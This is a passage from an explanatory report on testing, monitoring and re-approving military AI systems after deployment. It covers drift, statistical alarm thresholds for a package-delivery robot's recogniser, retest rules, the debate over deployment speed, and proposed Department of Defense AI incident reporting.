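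This officer's duty continues after a system enters service. The three American officials review a weapon twice, and after that only if it changes substantially. However, they must decide on each weapon individually, whereas an officer responsible for dozens of projects may know little about any one of them. An evaluator in either country still needs to know who will decide what to do if the recogniser starts to fail.

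### Why approval is provisional

An approval covers one version of a model in the conditions that evaluators examined. Drift can make the approval out of date even if nobody changes the system, and sometimes even if the inputs look the same as before. For example, if an enemy starts mounting launchers on ordinary lorries, an image that the model correctly dismissed last year may now show a target.

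Nagy and Miller concluded in 2021 that NOSSA might be responsible for continuously monitoring safety after certification, which they called "a significant change". They recommended frequent reviews of how deployed systems perform and special follow-up with operators in the first years of use. They advised against updating training data on platforms deployed on operations, because the processes for doing so were "not well understood", and wanted NOSSA to re-examine every data update.

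Nagy and Miller admitted that NOSSA would not be able to keep pace with this work as ML spread. For example, if 50 systems each had a monthly update and each review took one person two weeks, NOSSA would need about 25 full-time reviewers. Nagy and Miller called for other Navy and defence organisations to start developing new procedures. They also noted that training sets are often too large to transmit reliably to a ship, and suggested delivering them on secured storage devices. A developer who retrains the model ashore has to transmit only the new parameters, which usually make a much smaller file, but the crew still needs to check that the file arrived intact.

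Policy has since moved towards faster updates. The 2023 directive requires testers to confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", which is nearly the opposite of keeping deployed models fixed. The department's preferred process for buying software is also designed for frequent releases.

It is not clear that monitoring has kept up. The directive requires it for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. For other military AI, the department's Responsible AI tenets encourage monitoring, but they come from a memo that is "not a department instruction", as Alissa Czyz points out in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Czyz directed the GAO review in which three of ten officials didn't know whether anyone would monitor their project.

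### What to log and check

The robots should log the inputs, outputs, software version and operator's actions that accident investigators need, as well as the light and weather at each delivery. Someone should later add the outcome and how they know it. If storage is short, the unit can keep every score but only a random sample of the images, plus every image the operator rejected.

The unit can then make three kinds of check. In the first, the robot processes a fixed set of stored images before a mission and compares its outputs with those recorded at approval. A difference suggests a damaged file or a faulty processor. This check can't reveal drift, because the stored images never change.

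An input check compares recent conditions with those in the evaluation. It might show that more deliveries now take place at dusk, or that the recogniser's scores have fallen. Nobody needs to know the right answers, so the check can work within days, but it will miss a thief whose disguise gives a normal image and a high score.

An outcome check compares the recogniser's answers with the truth. It is the most direct check but often the hardest to do, because in combat it may be impossible to find out who took the package or what the missile hit. The outcomes that can be confirmed may come mostly from quiet streets, where the recogniser also does best. The operator's approval is a poor substitute for confirmation, since a lookalike who fools the operator will be logged as a success.

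### A worked example: error rising from 2% to 5%

Suppose that during the evaluation the recogniser erred in 1% of daylight deliveries and 11% of dusk deliveries. A tenth of the deliveries were at dusk, so the average error rate was 2%. In November the days get shorter, and 40% of deliveries now take place at dusk. The average error rate rises to 5%, although the rate in each condition has not changed.

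To detect this from outcomes, the monitoring team needs enough labelled cases, meaning deliveries for which it knows the right answer. The team wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate is still 2%, and an 80% chance of an alarm if it has reached 5%. These choices give the values 1.645 and 0.842 in the usual approximation:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.05 × 0.95)) / (0.05 − 0.02)]² ≈ 190

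The team would raise the alarm at eight or more errors in 190 cases. This gives about a 4% chance of a false alarm and a 74% chance of detecting the rise, which differ slightly from the targets because errors come in whole numbers.

If a unit makes 40 deliveries a week and can confirm the outcome of ten, it needs 19 weeks to collect 190 confirmed cases. In that time the recogniser would pick the wrong person about 38 times, compared with 15 at the old rate. Five such units pooling their results would need about four weeks.

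The input check is much faster here. The team could raise an alarm when four or more deliveries in a batch of 13 take place at dusk. This would detect the shift from 10% to 40% about 83% of the time in any one batch. The unit completes a batch every two or three days. The alarm would also be false about five times a year, so the first response should be mild, such as checking the schedule to see whether the change is real.

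The team can also keep a running score instead of waiting for a full batch of outcomes. Each error adds 0.92 and each correct answer subtracts 0.03, but the score never falls below zero. Each change is the natural logarithm of the result's probability at a 5% error rate divided by its probability at a 2% error rate. If the alarm is set at 3, four errors within 25 labelled deliveries will trigger it. Before choosing that level, engineers should simulate a long run at a 2% error rate to see how often the alarm goes off falsely.

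The team should settle the responses before the robots enter service:

| Signal | Response | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| A stored image gives a different answer | Keep the robot back | Operator |
| Four or more of a batch of 13 deliveries were at dusk | If the change is real, deliver only in daylight and label a sample of the dusk images | Unit commander and monitoring team |
| The running score reaches 3 | Switch to the traditional recognition method and look for the cause | Unit commander and monitoring team |
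| A package reaches a stranger | Suspend the function in every unit with the same version | Programme manager, while evaluators investigate |

Restricting the robots to daylight would bring the recogniser's error rate down to 1%. If the cause turned out to be something the unit couldn't avoid or detect, the programme would have to withdraw the function until it had a fix.

Anyone responsible for the robots should be able to restrict the function, but only the official who accepted the original risk should be able to restore it, after hearing from the evaluator. In combat, a commander may judge that sending robots out at dusk is less dangerous than sending soldiers. This could be the right decision, but the commander is accepting a new risk and should record the decision that way.

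### Which changes need a retest

A change needs no retest only if it can't affect the inputs, the model, the timing or what operators see and do. A partial retest is enough if the change affects one of these and the evaluator can show where its effects stop. Anything else needs a full retest. The robots might face changes like these:

| Change | Retest |
|---|---|
| A crew loads an exact copy of the approved files onto an identical replacement robot | None, once the checksums match |
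| The camera gets a new mount | Partial: tests with the real camera, including error rates |
| Operators get a new screen | Partial: tests of supervision |
| The developer retrains the recogniser for the same job | Partial: every test of the model alone on new images, then a sample of system and operator tests |
| Units want to use the robots in snow, outside the approved conditions | Full, in snow |
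| The robot may release a package without approval | Full, with a new safety rating and a new decision on the risk |

Retraining needs so much testing because it can change every parameter. If the old version gets 20 of 1,000 test images wrong and the new one gets 15 wrong, the new version might have corrected 15 of the old errors and introduced ten of its own. If all ten involve strangers who look like the recipient, the new version could be more dangerous despite making fewer errors overall. The improvement could also be luck. If the two versions were equally accurate, the 25 images that only one of them got wrong would split at least as unevenly as 15 to 10 in about 42% of such comparisons.

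The earlier tests of operators may not apply to the new version either. Operators who have learned that the old version often gets hoods wrong will check hoods closely and miss the new version's mistakes. If the developer retrained on logged deliveries and treated each approval as a correct label, it will also have trained the new version on the operators' mistakes.

Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review of an autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that the weapon falls outside its earlier approval. The directive doesn't define "substantially", and several small updates could add up to a large change without any of them prompting a review. Evaluators should therefore compare each version with the one officials approved, as well as with the one before it. Even when a change doesn't require a new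 senior review, the directive requires testing to make sure that critical safety features still work.

### The dispute over speed

The department's January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" fighting force. Under the strategy, the department aims to deploy the newest models within 30 days of public release and sets up a board that can waive requirements not fixed in law. In a speech that month, Hegseth argued that the national security risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", NPR reported.

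There is a serious case for releasing updates immediately. By the time a year-long evaluation approves a model, the model may be obsolete and the enemy may have changed tactics. Waiting also harms people. If a new recogniser cuts errors from 5% to 2% and the units make 1,000 deliveries a month, each month of delay means 30 extra wrong matches. Even if one update in five made things worse, immediate release would still reduce errors on average unless the bad updates pushed the error rate above 17%. Monitoring would reduce errors further by shortening the time that bad updates stay in use.

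The pressure is unlikely to ease. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. The command is due to reach its first level of readiness by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

The critics' best argument is also about military power. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed revision of the directive could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that host countries might respond by restricting US bases or flights. An enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded system to cause such an incident and provoke those restrictions. Losing a base could then harm the military far more than a few months of testing would. Six of the ten officials in the GAO review also said their teams had identified risks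 in using their project in operations, according to NPR.

The case for speed depends on finding mistakes early and being able to undo them. Maintenance software meets both conditions, since a mechanic soon learns whether a part was really worn out, so it makes sense to release updates quickly and watch the results. A component that selects targets may meet neither, because its errors can kill people and true labels are scarce. Monitoring can't replace testing for such a component, but the programme can shorten the wait for updates by preparing automated tests in advance and giving each new version to one unit first. NSPM-11 emphasizes speed but also includes requirements for testing the security and reliability of AI systems, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.

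### Reporting incidents

A unit that has one strange failure may put it down to bad luck, even if ten other units have had the same failure. In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed, as part of the annual defence bill, a Department of Defense programme to collect reports of such failures. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (Brown, Joe and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's notice to clients, describes the programme as the first of its kind.

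The proposal defines an incident as an event in which an AI system causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits or performs materially worse. Near misses would therefore count, such as a wrong match that the operator stopped. A separate category covers weaknesses that someone could exploit or that could affect safety or the mission. Service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors could make protected reports, and one official would manage the programme.

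Brown and colleagues note that the definitions are very broad and that contractors might become more reluctant to show the government unfinished models. The protection is also limited, since it rules out action against a contractor only "on the basis of that report alone". With definitions this broad, a unit making 40 deliveries a week at a 2% error rate would average almost one reportable near miss a week. Units could submit these as routine counts and save full reports for actual harm, new kinds of error and rates above the approved limit.

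The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a narrower draft on 10 June. It would require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It would also write the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. As of early December 2026, it isn't clear whether either reporting requirement has survived into a final bill. A programme that wants incident reports in the meantime can require them in its contract and in the conditions of approval.
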